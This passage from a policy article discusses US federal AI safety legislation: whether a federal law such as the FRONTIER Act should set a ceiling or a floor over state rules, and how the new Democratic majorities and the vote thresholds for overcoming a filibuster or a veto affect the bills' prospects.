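Supporters of a ceiling want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, promises "a uniform national standard". A model is the same product in every state, and a lab can't easily train separate versions for Illinois and Texas. With 50 sets of definitions and deadlines, safety staff could spend time during an emergency working out which forms to send to which states. The burden would be heaviest for small developers.

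The three state laws share most of their text, so the patchwork is still small. The states have also been more willing than Congress to act. If Congress barred states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones and then failed to update the federal rules, no state could fill a gap revealed by the next incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that courts might strike down part of the federal law after it had displaced the state laws.

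Trahan has moved toward the critics. Planned revisions would keep state laws that protect people more and override weaker ones "to create a federal floor", according to a November 19 summary reported by Broadband Breakfast. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead alone. Lieu also says he would reject a federal ceiling, and is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. The Senate draft would override state laws, but the extent hasn't been published.

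A floor would also lead to disputes. If a state had a shorter deadline than the federal law but a narrower definition of an incident, a court would have to decide which law was more protective. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by requiring the laws to be compared one duty at a time, so that the shorter deadline and the broader definition both applied. Companies would then face less uniform rules than Obernolte wants, but they could still follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere.

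### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November. In the Congress that meets in January, they will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes in the Senate, because Thune will lose control of the schedule and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Chuck Schumer, re-elected as Democratic leader on December 1, will have the most influence over the schedule. In the House, Lieu will join the party's leadership.

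That makes a federal ceiling less likely and improves the prospects of bills stuck in committee. But those bills will lapse when the current Congress ends, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Lieu still wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

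Democrats won't be able to pass whatever they like. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favor, they would still need:

| Step | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 − 56 = 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 − 56 = 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 − 259 = 31 |

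Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, because several Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, already want action. But Trump, who has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", could veto it, and overriding a veto would be much harder. Wiblin expects measures that both parties support to have the best chance. These may include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. Congress could also attach them to a bill the president can't easily veto, such as one that funds the government.

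Several states could act sooner. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, and each could copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois or pass stricter ones. As more states do so, the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws will become stronger, and state officials will have more to lose from a federal limit on how strict those laws can be.
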